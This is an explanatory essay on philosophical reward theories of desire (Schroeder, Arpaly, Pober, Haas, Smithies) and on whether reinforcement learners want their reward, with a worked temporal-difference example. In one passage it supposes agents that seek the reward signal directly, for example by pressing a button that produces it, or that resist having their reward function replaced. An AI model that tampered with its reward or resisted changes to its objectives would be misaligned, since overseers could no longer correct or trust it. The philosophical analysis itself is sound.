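# Reward theories of desire and whether reinforcement learners want their reward

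## What do "reward" and "desire" mean in this debate?

Reward theories of desire, in the philosophy of mind, hold that wanting something is fundamentally a fact about learning. On such a view, to want juice is to have a brain in which juice counts as a reward, so that getting juice strengthens the behaviour that led to it. The philosophers Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly based the best-known version on findings about the brain's reward system. They identify a desire with how that system treats a thing when it arrives. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, instead identifies a desire with the system's prediction that the thing will be rewarding.

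In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error, "reward" means a number that a training process uses to adjust a program's behaviour. Some researchers who study the resulting programs argue that a trained program need not want this number, or anything else. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the reward theories of desire. These researchers and the reward theorists use the same mathematics, and much of their dispute depends on what they mean by "reward" and "want".

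### Desire

Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit, meaning that beliefs should fit the world, whereas the world should fit our desires. If someone believes there is tea in the cupboard and there is none, her belief is at fault and she ought to drop it. If she instead wants there to be tea in the cupboard, the lack of tea doesn't put her desire at fault, and if anything ought to change, it is what's in the cupboard. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) describes beliefs as aiming at truth and desires as aiming at satisfaction. Direction of fit is a metaphor, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), there is little sign of agreement on what it literally means.

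According to the action theory, the most common account of desire, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. This simple version counts too many dispositions as desires. A woman who stutters, for example, is disposed to stutter, but she hardly wants to. Defenders of the theory therefore usually add belief, so that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* will bring it about.

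Not everyone thinks this is enough. Lauria and Deonna contrast the action-centred view with an evaluative one, on which desiring something means seeing it as good in some way. They retell a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man switches on every radio he comes across, though he does not enjoy the sound and sees nothing good in a radio's being on. Quinn thought the man does not want the radios on. A trained program that reliably heads for one spot on a screen can look a lot like this man.

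Desires also have contents, which we can find by asking what would satisfy them. "She wants tea" leaves open whether owning a cup of tea without drinking it would satisfy her, or drinking one next year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry applies the same test to an owl that wants a vole, so a creature does not need to be able to say what it wants for the test to apply.

An *intrinsic* desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and an *instrumental* desire is a desire for something as a means to something else. A father can have both at once if he wants his daughter to do well for her own sake and also because he sleeps badly when she does not. Schroeder and Arpaly offer a theory of intrinsic desire only.

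The other distinction is between occurrent and standing desires. An *occurrent* desire is active in the mind now, while a *standing* desire persists even when it is inactive. Someone who has wanted new skates for months, for example, still wants them when she is asleep. Some philosophers deny that standing desires are real desires and count them as mere dispositions to form desires. If they are right, a creature or program wants nothing while it is idle.

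### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner acts in steps. At each step it faces a *state*, which is the situation as far as the learner can detect it. For a robot that collects empty cans, the state might be its battery charge and sensor readings. The robot takes an *action*, such as searching, waiting or going back to recharge. It then receives a number, called the *reward*, and a new state. The *policy* maps states to actions, often by giving each action a probability, and it alone determines how the learner acts.

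The *return* is the total reward from some moment onward. Rewards that come later usually count for less, by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes on the next step, 0.9 if it comes on the step after that, and 0.81 if it comes a step later. The designer aims for a policy with a high expected return.

Most steps bring no reward, so the learner needs a way to tell promising states from poor ones. A *value estimate*, V, is a learned prediction of the return from a state under the current policy. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, illustrates the difference between reward and value with coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding, while grinding the beans has high expected value because it leads to the drink, even though it isn't rewarding in itself. This clearly resembles the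 distinction between intrinsic and instrumental desire, though whether the parallel holds depends on the theory of desire. In many systems, a separate component called the *critic* learns the value estimates, and the training process uses them to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

A critic can learn efficiently through temporal-difference learning, which compares each prediction with the next one instead of waiting to compare the first prediction with the final outcome. Haas borrows an example from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday she gives 60%. She can tell on Tuesday that Monday's figure was probably too high and lower it then, without waiting for Saturday.

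The quantity that drives this correction is the *reward prediction error*, δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

Here r is the reward just received. The first two terms together are the learner's new, better-informed estimate, and the last term is its old one. δ is positive when things have gone better than expected and negative when they have gone worse. The learner then adds δ, multiplied by a fraction called the learning rate, to its old estimate.

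To see how the equation works, suppose a light comes on and a moment later an animal gets juice worth 1. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and all value estimates start at 0. Because the light comes at unpredictable moments, the value of the state before it can stay at 0 throughout. The value after the juice is also 0, because the trial is over.

On the first trial the animal doesn't yet expect juice after the light, so the error when the light comes on is 0. The juice is completely unexpected, so the error when it arrives is δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Half of that is added to the estimate for the light, which rises to 0.5. On the second trial the light produces an error of 0.5, since it takes the animal from a state worth 0 to one worth 0.5, and the error at the juice falls to 0.5. On the fourth trial the experimenter withholds the juice.

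| Trial | Value of the light beforehand | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

Over the trials, the error moves back from the juice to the light. If the juice fails to come, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, even though nothing has happened to the animal. Recordings from dopamine neurons show a very similar pattern, which is one reason philosophers of desire care about the equation.

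The fourth trial also bears on direction of fit. The missing juice shows that the value estimate was too high, and the learner lowers the estimate rather than finding juice to make it true. In that respect a value estimate behaves like a belief. If anything in a reinforcement learner has the direction of fit of a desire, the more natural candidate is the policy, or the policy and the estimates together.

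The learner in the table is *model-free*. It adjusts its estimates directly from experience and has no representation of what leads to what. After one omission the light still has a value of 0.4375, and it would take several more trials without juice to bring that near zero. A *model-based* learner plans using a model of its environment. Haas's example is a chess player who looks several moves ahead through a tree of possibilities. If such a learner found out that the juice bottle was empty, it could work out at once that the light no longer led to juice. Most animals that psychologists have studied seem to do some of both, and the difference matters a good deal in deciding whether a learner *wants* an outcome or merely has a habit that used to produce it.

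### Three senses of "reward"

The word "reward" has at least three uses, and all of them appear in the juice experiment. The *reward object* is the thing in the world that triggers the signal, here the juice. The *reward signal* is the number 1 that goes into the equation; in an animal, its counterpart is some event in the brain. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns 1 to juice and 0 to everything else. The prediction error is different from all three. On the third trial, for example, the signal is still 1, but the error has shrunk to 0.25.

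The question "Does the agent want its reward?" means something different for each sense of "reward". If "reward" means the object, the question is whether the agent wants juice. One would expect an agent that wants juice to keep choosing it even if it knew that the signal would no longer follow. If "reward" means the signal, the question is whether the agent wants the number to be high. An agent that wants this values juice only as a means, and should press a button that produces the signal without juice if offered one.

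Wanting the reward function is less clear, because it could mean two things. An agent might want whatever the function scores highly, including things it never encountered in training, or it might have a desire about the function itself. Suppose someone proposes to replace the function with one that always returns 1. An agent that wants the signal should welcome the change, but an agent that wants the outcomes favoured by the present function should resist it, if it understands that its future behaviour will follow the new function.

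The agent might also want a fourth thing, a *reward correlate*, which is a feature that regularly accompanied reward in training but that nobody would call the agent's reward. The light is one example. Another is being at the far right of the level in a video game where the coin always lies there. As long as the correlate and the object occur together, an agent that wants the correlate behaves just like an agent that wants the object.

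The source of a machine's reward signal is clear because a designer chose the reward function, but animals have no such designer. Haas discusses what the psychologists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield call the paradox of reward. The taste of an apple reaches the brain as just another sensation, and the animal's own nervous system has to make it rewarding. One possible explanation is that evolution supplied mechanisms for basic cases, such as food and water. Another is that people also set goals for themselves, and reward measures how close they are to reaching them. Both could be true, and Haas leaves the question open. But if the second is even partly right, some human rewards depend on goals people already have, which makes it harder to explain all wanting in terms of reward.

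### The reward hypothesis

Computer scientists often talk as though it were obvious what a reinforcement learner wants. This is partly because of the *reward hypothesis*, Sutton's proposal that any goal or purpose can be described as maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over *histories*, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They then prove that a suitable reward function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of these are the standard ones from the theory of rational choice:

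- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana still does so when each comes mixed with the same chance of chocolate.
- Continuity: given a good, a middling and a bad prospect, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one.

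These already guarantee a utility number, u, for every history, and one could define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step raises u. Such a reward might depend on everything that had happened so far, however, and a learner with limited memory might be unable to compute it. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes the difficulty. It requires that putting the same experience t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) that depends on t alone. The utility of a history then breaks up step by step:

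u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

which is the discounted return again, with a discount that may vary from step to step.

Some reasonable-looking goals fail these conditions. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that completeness rules out values that cannot be compared, and some philosophers think happiness and justice are such values. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate argue that no ordinary single-number reward can express certain tasks that involve several objectives or an aversion to risk. Bowling and colleagues agree that some such goals fall outside the hypothesis, and identify which axiom each one breaks.

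For the question of desire, though, it matters more whose goals these are. Bowling and colleagues separate two cases. With *subjective goals*, the agent that maximizes the reward also holds the preferences, and it can compute the reward from its own observations. With *objective goals*, a designer holds the preferences and sends the learner a signal that reflects them. The theorem covers both cases, but nearly all training of artificial agents involves objective goals. There, the theorem establishes that a reward function can rank policies in the same order as the designer would, but it does not follow that a highly ranked policy has the designer's preferences.

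The term "agent" has no settled meaning. Abel and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. The term could mean the policy alone, the policy together with its critic, or the whole process, including the updates. In an animal, these all work together in one body for life, but in an artificial system the updates may stop when training ends, and the policy is then deployed without them.

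There are three possible answers to what a trained policy wants when it reliably goes to the juice. The first is *reward*, meaning the signal. On this view, the policy goes to the juice because the signal comes from there, and it would get the signal another way if it could. The second is *what reward tracked*, which might be the juice, as the designer hoped, or the light. We could tell which only in a situation that separated the two. The third is *nothing*. On this view, training has produced a mapping from the light to an approach, and the policy no more wants juice than Quinn's man wants the radios on.

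## Why would wanting something consist in its being a reward?

A thirsty rat that gets water when it presses a lever soon presses the lever more often. Water has much less effect on a rat that has just drunk its fill. What strengthens an animal's behaviour therefore seems to depend on what the animal wants. The philosopher Fred Dretske drew on this connection in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that an animal's desires determine which states of affairs will drive its reward-based learning. He did not turn this into a complete theory of desire.

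Lauria and Deonna's introduction to *The Nature of Desire* (2017) lists Dretske among the many philosophers who think desires are essentially states that move us to act. The two descriptions of him are compatible, since someone could think both that wanting water is being moved to get it and that water reinforces behaviour because the animal wants it.

Timothy Schroeder, Dretske's doctoral student, went further in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). The three faces are action, pleasure and reward, and Schroeder argued that only reward belongs to the nature of desire. On this view, to want something just is to have it as a source of reward learning. The urge to act and the pleasure of success are common effects of wanting, but a creature could want things without them. Arpaly and Schroeder built a theory of moral motivation on this view in *In Praise of Desire* (2014).

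### Constituting something as a reward

According to the 2014 definition, which Pober quotes, to have an intrinsic desire that P is "to constitute P as a reward", where P is a state of affairs such as one's drinking some juice or one's father being happy. "Constitute" here means roughly "make". An animal can make juice a reward, though juice isn't one in itself, by being organised so that getting juice changes what the animal does later.

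In Arpaly and Schroeder's technical sense, a reward is whatever triggers a particular kind of learning. A pupil learns in this way to speak more in class when she speaks, something she likes follows, and she becomes more likely to speak again. She need not memorise a fact or draw a conclusion. An ordinary reward usually takes some effort to earn, and its recipient may not notice it, as when a bonus arrives in a bank account she never checks. A reward in the technical sense requires no effort, but the brain must register it for it to affect learning.

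The learning can change perception as well as behaviour. Most sighted people who run a finger over the Braille in a lift can't make out how the dots are arranged. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu uses this to explain Schroeder's idea in *Is "desire" a natural kind term?* (2005), a blog post he wrote as Neil the Ethical Werewolf. Blind readers can feel the arrangement because, while they were learning, telling the dots apart correctly brought them something they wanted, such as understanding the word or a teacher's praise, and each success strengthened the ability.

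Arpaly and Schroeder's example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer with a more experienced partner. Juan sees his partner approach and takes a matching step back. The partner smiles and the dance goes on smoothly. If Juan's brain responds by releasing a positive learning signal, then the smile was a reward, and Juan will be more likely to step back the next time. On the theory, it follows that he wanted his partner to smile, whatever he was thinking about at that moment. He probably has an intrinsic desire for his partner's approval, and wanted the smile only as an instance of that approval. Philosophers call the desire for the smile a *realizer* desire. An instrumental desire would be for something that leads to approval, such as dancing lessons.

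In Schroeder's 2004 version of the definition, which Haas quotes, an organism uses its capacity to represent P, in perception or in thought, to make P a reward. This means that when the organism represents P as being the case, the representation contributes to a learning signal, which strengthens the dispositions that were active just before. Aversion works the same way, except that the representation contributes to a punishment signal, which weakens dispositions.

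An animal still wants juice after it has learned to expect it, and the word "contributes" lets the theory allow for this. In the earlier experiment, the juice contributed its full 1 to the calculation on every trial, but the prediction error shrank because the animal's expectation came to cancel out most of that 1.

The light in that experiment also came to produce a positive error. On Schroeder's theory, the animal need not want the light for its own sake. An intrinsic desire requires a representation that could still drive learning without any continued link to some other reward, and the light would lose this ability if the juice stopped following it.

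On this view, a desire is a lasting feature of how the system is organised. Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying a desire with the momentary burst of activity that produces a learning signal, but rejected the idea because people keep their desires while asleep or under anaesthetic. Pober compares the lasting state to a light bulb with a switch, which is there whether or not it is lit. Representing the desired thing is like flipping the switch, and the learning signal is like the bulb lighting up.

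This gives Schroeder an answer to philosophers who regard standing desires as mere dispositions to form real ones. In an example from his Stanford Encyclopedia entry, a woman named Nora notices a new tin of tea on her boyfriend's kitchen counter. She notices it because she already wanted to know what tea was available, though that desire had no effect on her until then. Something in Nora must have been there all along to explain why she noticed the tin, and Schroeder thinks calling it a desire is closer to ordinary thinking than calling it the basis of a disposition to form one.

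### The object and the signal

According to the theory, desire depends on a learning signal, but that doesn't make the signal the object of the desire. Juan wants approval because the relevant representation is about approval. The signal explains why approval is a reward for him, even if he has never heard of the signal. To want the signal itself, he would have to be able to represent it, and that representation would have to drive his learning in its own right. A neuroscientist might conceivably acquire such a desire, among many others. In the juice experiment, the theory implies that the animal wants the juice, which is the reward object.

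The philosopher Richard Holton, reviewing *In Praise of Desire*, nevertheless finds a kind of psychological egoism in the theory, because in it reward for the agent drives every action. If egoism means that people only want things for themselves, this confuses the reward signal with the thing wanted. A mother for whom her son's success is a reward wants *him* to succeed, even though the learning happens in her own brain.

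Holton's other worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that a judgement about what would be best might move us however unrewarding we found it. The theory doesn't allow for this. Arpaly and Schroeder explain good will in general by saying that good people have intrinsic desires for the right ends, and they can reply the same way here. But then everyone who acts well out of good will must have a reward system that responds to those ends, and it's an open question whether everyone does.

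The theory also needs an account of what a representation represents, because the definition of desire does not settle this. Juan's brain responded to a smile, a sign of approval, and a pattern of light on his retina. If the representation that drove his learning represented only the smile, then he wanted the smile.

### Why desire isn't just what moves us

Quinn imagines a man, whom Pober calls Radioman, who is disposed to turn radios on. He has the disposition that the action theory requires for desire, but he apparently doesn't want the radios to be on. Arpaly and Schroeder can agree that he doesn't, because the disposition alone is not enough to make a radio's being on a reward.

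They may succeed with this case because Quinn told us so little about it. Pober mentions a modified Radioman whose reward system generates the right sort of signal when a radio comes on. He is otherwise as Quinn described him, taking no pleasure in the radios and seeing no point in having them on. The reward theory implies that this man wants them on. Anyone who finds that as implausible as what the action theory implies about the original Radioman should doubt that being a reward is sufficient for being wanted.

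Schroeder's main argument against the action theory is that desires are not the only states that move us, since habits and intentions do too. Someone who has just moved house may drive to the old address out of habit, without wanting to go there. The version of the theory that includes belief can exclude many habits, because they don't adjust when the person's beliefs change. But it doesn't easily separate intentions from desires, because intentions do adjust. For example, a woman who intends to see the dentist will take the bus if she learns that the trains aren't running.

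The encyclopedia entry adds a tennis example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A nervous player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and this belief disposes him to serve that way. By the action theory's definition, he wants to double fault, which is surely wrong. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau have proposed versions of the theory that avoid this result by defining a desire as a state whose biological function is to produce action. A belief about double faults doesn't have the function of causing them.

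People also seem to have desires that no action could serve. Someone can want a committee to decide in their favour regardless of what they do, or wish they had never been born. The reward theory can easily explain the committee case, since news of a favourable decision can drive learning even if the person did nothing to bring it about. An action theorist could reply that these attitudes are mere wishes, or that they still involve some disposition to act, which sensible people rarely act on. Neither reply is absurd, so these cases are a weaker objection to the action theory than the difficulty about intentions.

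### Why desire isn't a disposition to pleasure

Hedonic theories explain desire through pleasure. On a simple version, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems to be the case and displeased when it seems not to be. This implies that Radioman doesn't want to turn on the radios, because he gets no pleasure from them. It also allows that someone paralysed by a brain injury might still want things, which is hard to allow for on the action theory.

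Schroeder objects to the view that desire is a disposition to pleasure. If it were, mild depression should dull desire as much as it dulls pleasure, but he argues that it dulls desire less. News of his daughter's success might give a mildly depressed father much less joy than it would have a year ago, but it would be odd to conclude that he now cares much less whether she succeeds.

Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, replies that depression can *mask* a disposition without removing it. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break if dropped. Smithies describes a depressed woman, Barbara, who asks a bartender to leave a game on the television and feels nothing when he agrees. Normally she would have been mildly pleased, and Smithies holds that she still has the disposition to be pleased but depression masks it.

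Whether this works depends on what distinguishes a masked disposition from a lost one. We can point to the glass's structure, which the foam leaves unchanged. Schroeder points out that it's hard to draw the distinction in more basic terms, and Smithies answers that this is a problem for any analysis of dispositions, not for hedonic theories in particular. That seems fair, but if Barbara keeps her disposition because some underlying structure in her brain is intact, Schroeder can ask why we shouldn't identify the desire with that structure.

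Smithies thinks the simple hedonic theory fails for a different reason. Charlotte wants to watch an obscure sport again, partly because she doesn't know if she ever will. She would lose interest as soon as she became sure either way. So she wants to watch it but isn't disposed to be pleased on learning that she will. On his revised theory, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in what one imagines when one imagines having it, or displeasure when one imagines not having it. Earlier hedonists such as Moritz Schlick had a similar idea, explaining action by present pleasure in the thought of a future outcome.

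Smithies's version has a clear advantage over the reward theory in explaining self-knowledge. Charlotte can find out whether she wants to watch the sport by imagining it and noticing how she feels. Schroeder holds that desires are never themselves conscious, so on his theory she has to work out what she wants from its effects. This is plausible for some desires, since people sometimes discover what they wanted only when they get it, but less plausible for a thirsty person's desire for a drink.

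Schroeder's theory explains the strength of desires better than Smithies's does. For Smithies, a desire is as strong as the pleasure one is disposed to take in imagining its object. The encyclopedia entry describes an adult who cares about a child called Cecilia. He finds the thought of a dog biting her terrible and the thought of her catching chicken pox only a little upsetting, though he might judge the two to be about equally bad for her. It would be strange to say that he wants to prevent the bite much more strongly than the chicken pox. For Schroeder, a desire's strength is its contribution to learning, so feelings can vary in this way while the desire stays the same. But his theory would face the same difficulty if the learning signal also turned out to rise and fall with the adult's mood or with what he was used to.

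### Desire as a natural kind

These arguments raise problems for the rival theories, but they don't show that desire has anything to do with learning. To show that it does, Schroeder relies on a method that Pober calls natural kindism. People could identify water as the clear, drinkable liquid in rivers and lakes long before chemists discovered that it was H₂O. Those features helped people to pick water out, but its chemical structure is what makes it water. Natural kindists likewise start with the familiar causes and effects of a mental state, look for what plays that role in the brain, and identify the state with whatever they find.

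The method can also lead to the conclusion that there is no single thing to find. "Jade" turned out to cover two different minerals. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued that "emotion" covers at least two kinds of state with very different neural bases, and that scientists should therefore stop using it as the name of one kind. Schroeder believes that desire has fared better. His argument runs as follows:

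1. Desires are whatever in us causes the actions, feelings and thoughts that we associate with wanting.
2. In humans and many other animals these have a common cause, the brain's reward system.
3. The reward system is the kind of system it is because its output drives reward learning.
4. So to desire something is for it to be a source of reward learning.

Whether these effects have a common cause is a question for neuroscience, and some evidence suggests that they do. People with Parkinson's disease have a damaged dopamine system and lose motivation, and rats engineered to lack dopamine starve unless someone feeds or stimulates them. Holton accepts this evidence but draws a weaker conclusion. Perhaps every desire has to pass through the dopamine system to affect action, but some desires originate elsewhere. Damage to the system would then reduce motivation regardless of where the desires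 originated.

Even if there is a common cause, learning may not be what defines it. Carolyn Morillo applied the same method to the same brain system and concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. She argued that the release of dopamine *is* pleasure, and that it causes action when combined with belief. Schroeder replies that pleasure is one of the system's effects. Rats deprived of their reward systems can apparently still enjoy tastes, which they couldn't do if the system's activity were pleasure. This evidence counts against Morillo, but it does less to show that learning matters more than motivation, which the system also produces. Schroeder chooses learning because the mathematics of reinforcement learning describes what the system computes, much as chemistry describes what water is made of. But someone who thinks the system's purpose is to get animals to act could accept the same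 mathematics.

Sinhababu supports the point with two imaginary species, granting for the sake of argument that the human reward system explains both pleasure and motivation. The Unconditionable are born with all the abilities that we need reward learning to acquire, and no reward signal can change their dispositions. They have a state that combines with their beliefs to produce action, and they feel excited when they succeed and frustrated when they fail, but the reward theory implies that they want nothing. The Creatures of Habit have reward systems like ours, except that these systems only strengthen and weaken tics. If a tic happens just before something that counts as a reward for them, even by coincidence, they repeat the tic more often. The reward theory implies that they have desires, even though they never do anything because they believe it will bring the reward about.

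Sinhababu thinks both verdicts are wrong, and concludes that causing action and pleasure is essential to desire. A defender of the reward theory might say that the Creatures of Habit have desires that are cut off from their usual effects. It is much harder to claim that the Unconditionable, who plan and suffer disappointment, want nothing. One reader of Sinhababu's post compared that claim to denying that a species has beliefs because its members, unlike humans, don't commit the gambler's fallacy. A trained program whose updates have stopped is roughly a real counterpart of the Unconditionable.

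Schroeder admits in the encyclopedia entry that learning-based theories are initially the least credible theories of desire. They imply that a creature could want sunny days without feeling good about them or being moved to do anything about the weather. He answers that our intuitions against this possibility shouldn't constrain a theory of a natural kind, any more than our ordinary idea of water should have constrained what chemists could conclude about it.

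A less drastic answer draws on Pober's distinction between two ways of defining desire. Arpaly and Schroeder use the familiar effects of desire only to locate the right brain state, which they then define in some other way. Pober prefers to define desire by its typical effects, and treats the brain state as what produces those effects in us. On his approach the Unconditionable could have desires, because some other state produces the same effects in them. But then reward learning is how desire works in creatures like us, and it no longer follows that every creature with desires must learn from reward.

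### What counts as wanting something for its own sake?

Schroeder also has a quicker argument from learning to desire, which relies on the word "reward". When we give someone a reward, we give her something she wants, so if the theory of reinforcement learning reveals what rewards are, it should also reveal what wanting is. But this argument uses "reward" in two senses. If a parent promises a child ice cream for tidying her room, the ice cream is a reward because she has earned it, and it affects her behaviour because she expects it. Reinforcement requires no earning, and it can work without foresight or awareness. A theory of what reinforces behaviour might therefore not explain rewards in the ordinary sense. This objection defeats the quick argument but doesn't affect the argument from a common cause, which never uses the word in its ordinary sense.

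The theory's treatment of hunger is more of a problem. Early on, *Three Faces of Desire* uses the desire for food as a standard example of desire. But how rewarding food is depends on appetite, and a bread roll that delights a child before dinner may leave her indifferent afterwards. Because Schroeder wants intrinsic desires to be stable, he ends up saying that the desire for food is instrumental and serves an unconscious intrinsic desire to keep blood sugar and similar quantities near a set level. On this account, a hungry child who reaches for a roll doesn't want to eat it for its own sake.

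That is hard to believe, and it also fits badly with the usual idea of an instrumental desire. Normally someone acquires an instrumental desire by reasoning, consciously or not, that one thing would help to bring about another, but the child has no views about her blood sugar. A reward theorist might do better to say that she has a conditional intrinsic desire, to eat *when hungry*. Philosophers already recognise conditional desires, such as the desire to have a beer later if one isn't too tired. The change would make Schroeder's theory somewhat less simple, since the same representation of bread would then drive learning at some times and not at others.

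The reward theory does not cover instrumental desires. Arpaly and Schroeder think these are of no independent interest and simply reflect a person's intrinsic desires and beliefs. Haas wants a theory that covers both intrinsic and instrumental desires, and she draws on reinforcement learning to build it. On her valuational theory, to desire that P is to attribute to P either a subjective reward or an expected value, which is a prediction of future reward. The attribution is *subpersonal*, meaning that a process in the brain makes it and the person need not be aware of it. The theory can therefore count wanting to grind the coffee beans as a desire, as well as wanting to drink the coffee. Pober also gives prediction a role, but in intrinsic desire.

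Haas's theory is broader than Schroeder's and uses more of the mathematics. It also requires less for something to count as a desire. In the juice experiment, the light acquires a high expected value through simple repetition, so on this theory the animal wants the light to come on, even if it has no idea that the light leads to juice. Value estimates also have the direction of fit of beliefs, so counting them as desires blurs the distinction between beliefs and desires.

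Haas goes further and suggests that philosophers may eventually replace the everyday notion of desire with the technical notions of reward and expected value. She expects this to help with questions about weakness of will, self-control and how much blame addicts deserve. On this proposal, once we knew what reward and value the animal's brain assigned to the light, there would be no further question of whether the animal really wanted it.

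## Do we desire what rewards us or what we expect to reward us?

The reward system tracks the reward an animal is getting now and the reward it can expect shortly, and learns from the difference between them. Arpaly and Schroeder tie desire to received reward, so a woman wants juice if getting juice counts as a reward for her. Pober accepts most of their theory but ties desire to expected reward, so she wants juice if her reward system predicts that juice will be rewarding. The two theories usually agree about what someone wants, because people mostly expect reward from the things that do reward them, but they disagree when the expectation is wrong.

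### Marge and Homer

Pober describes two such cases. Marge has never eaten frog legs, and the thought of them disgusts her. At a dinner party she tries some to avoid upsetting her host, loves them, and orders them from then on. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. Years later he buys one on a whim, and the sight of the wrapper makes his mouth water. But when he bites into the bar, he finds it far too sweet.

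Suppose a fully rewarding food is worth 1. Marge's reward system predicts 0 and receives 1, so her prediction error is +1. Homer's predicts 1 and receives 0, so his is −1. These figures follow the standard definition, which subtracts expected reward from received reward. Pober gives that definition too, but in the preceding paragraph he reverses the subtraction, which would flip both signs.

Pober argues that the original theory is wrong about both people. It implies that Marge wanted frog legs all along, even while the idea disgusted her, and that Homer had not wanted a Milky Way since childhood, though he bought one and unwrapped it with his mouth watering. It seems more natural to think, as the revised theory implies, that Marge acquired her desire at the dinner and that Homer wanted the bar until he tasted it.

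Homer's case works only if the bar gives him no reward. If it had been worth 0.4, his error would still have been negative, at −0.6, but the bar would have contributed positively to the learning signal. Schroeder defines desire by this contribution, so he could say that Homer wanted the bar, but less than Homer thought.

Pober also explains how Arpaly and Schroeder could redescribe the cases as they stand. Perhaps Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken, but didn't know that frog legs do. Homer wanted a certain taste experience, and falsely believed that the bar would still provide it. People may be unaware of the representations that drive their learning, so they can be mistaken about what they want. Schroeder is willing to find desires "where none were thought to exist before". He could add that Homer did want the bar as a means to the taste.

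This works fairly well for Marge but less well for Homer, because the bar may taste exactly as it did when he was a child. If his own tastes have changed, he got the experience he wanted and it didn't reward him. Arpaly and Schroeder would have to make his desire more general still, perhaps a desire for something delicious. But a theory is hard to test if its defenders can always adjust the content of a desire afterwards to fit whatever turned out to be rewarding. Pober doesn't think the cases refute the original theory, though, and he rests his main argument on something else.

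### The revised theory

In its final form, Pober's theory holds that to desire P is to expect, through the reward system's own predictions, that P will be rewarding. A standing desire is a lasting link in that system between P and the cues that predict it. In the juice experiment, the animal wants juice because it is organised so that signs of juice, such as the light, set off a learning signal. Unlike Haas's theory, Pober's does not imply that the animal wants the light, because the light only indicates the juice. The closest counterpart to desire in this sense in an artificial learner would be a value estimate.

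The words "through the reward system's own predictions" exclude ordinary beliefs. Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish intellectual expectations, which are beliefs, from visceral ones, such as the feeling that went with Homer's watering mouth. Pober treats the visceral feeling as a symptom of the reward system's prediction, and identifies the desire with the prediction. A man may believe a friend who tells him he will love opera and still have no desire to go. Similarly, Marge's case depends on her reward system having predicted nothing good from frog legs, whatever she believed. If the smell from the kitchen had already been a cue for a taste like chicken, the revised theory would imply that she wanted the frog legs before her first bite.

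The revised theory leaves out rewards that have no learned cue. Pober thinks these are very few, and are just the things we have no idea we will like. But they might include a newborn's first milk. If nothing yet predicts milk for the baby, the revised theory implies that she doesn't want it, even if she is crying. The original theory handles this case better, since milk can be a reward for her before she has ever had any.

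### The timing argument

Pober's main argument concerns when each part of the reward system is active:

1. Desires are states of the reward system, and they must be states that do what desires typically do.
2. Above all, desires move us to get things we don't have yet.
3. The response to received reward comes only when the thing arrives, whereas the predictive response can come as soon as there is a sign of it.
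4. So an occurrent desire, the kind that moves us, is a burst of predictive activity.
5. A standing desire is the lasting state that becomes active in an occurrent desire, like the bulb in Pober's comparison.
6. So standing desires are also states of the predictive part of the system.

Pober's argument resembles the "death of desire" principle, which Lauria and Deonna list among the dogmas about desire. It holds that we cannot desire what we think is already the case. If this were true, the response to receiving juice would come just as the desire for juice ended. The principle is doubtful, since a happily married man can surely want to be married. But Pober needs only the weaker claim that desires often have their effects before we get what we desire.

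Arpaly and Schroeder's best reply is to deny step 5. Their theory concerns standing desires, and a standing desire for juice exists before any juice arrives. It can affect what the animal does before the juice arrives, but only indirectly. Past rewards of juice taught the animal to expect juice after the light, and this expectation now moves it. Similarly, a teacher who marks essays only after they are handed in still influences the next essay, because her earlier marks have taught her pupils what she likes. On this reply, the predictive activity that moves us is an effect of the standing desire, and need not be the standing desire itself in action.

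This reply separates the desire from its usual effects. Before the dinner party, frog legs had never rewarded Marge, so she had learned nothing from her supposed desire for them, and it had not influenced what she did. Schroeder can accept that a desire may have no effects for years. But he and Arpaly identified desire with the reward system because that system causes the actions, feelings and thoughts that we associate with wanting. Pober finds it curious that they use these effects to choose the system and then ignore them when choosing which state of that system is the desire. The complaint is fair, because we have less reason to call a standing state a desire when it has less to do with those effects.

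Appealing to feelings instead of action doesn't help them much. Although delight at getting something might seem tied to received reward, Schroeder himself connects pleasure with changes in *expected* reward. Someone who wants to do her duty, for example, will feel a little better at the first signs that she is managing it.

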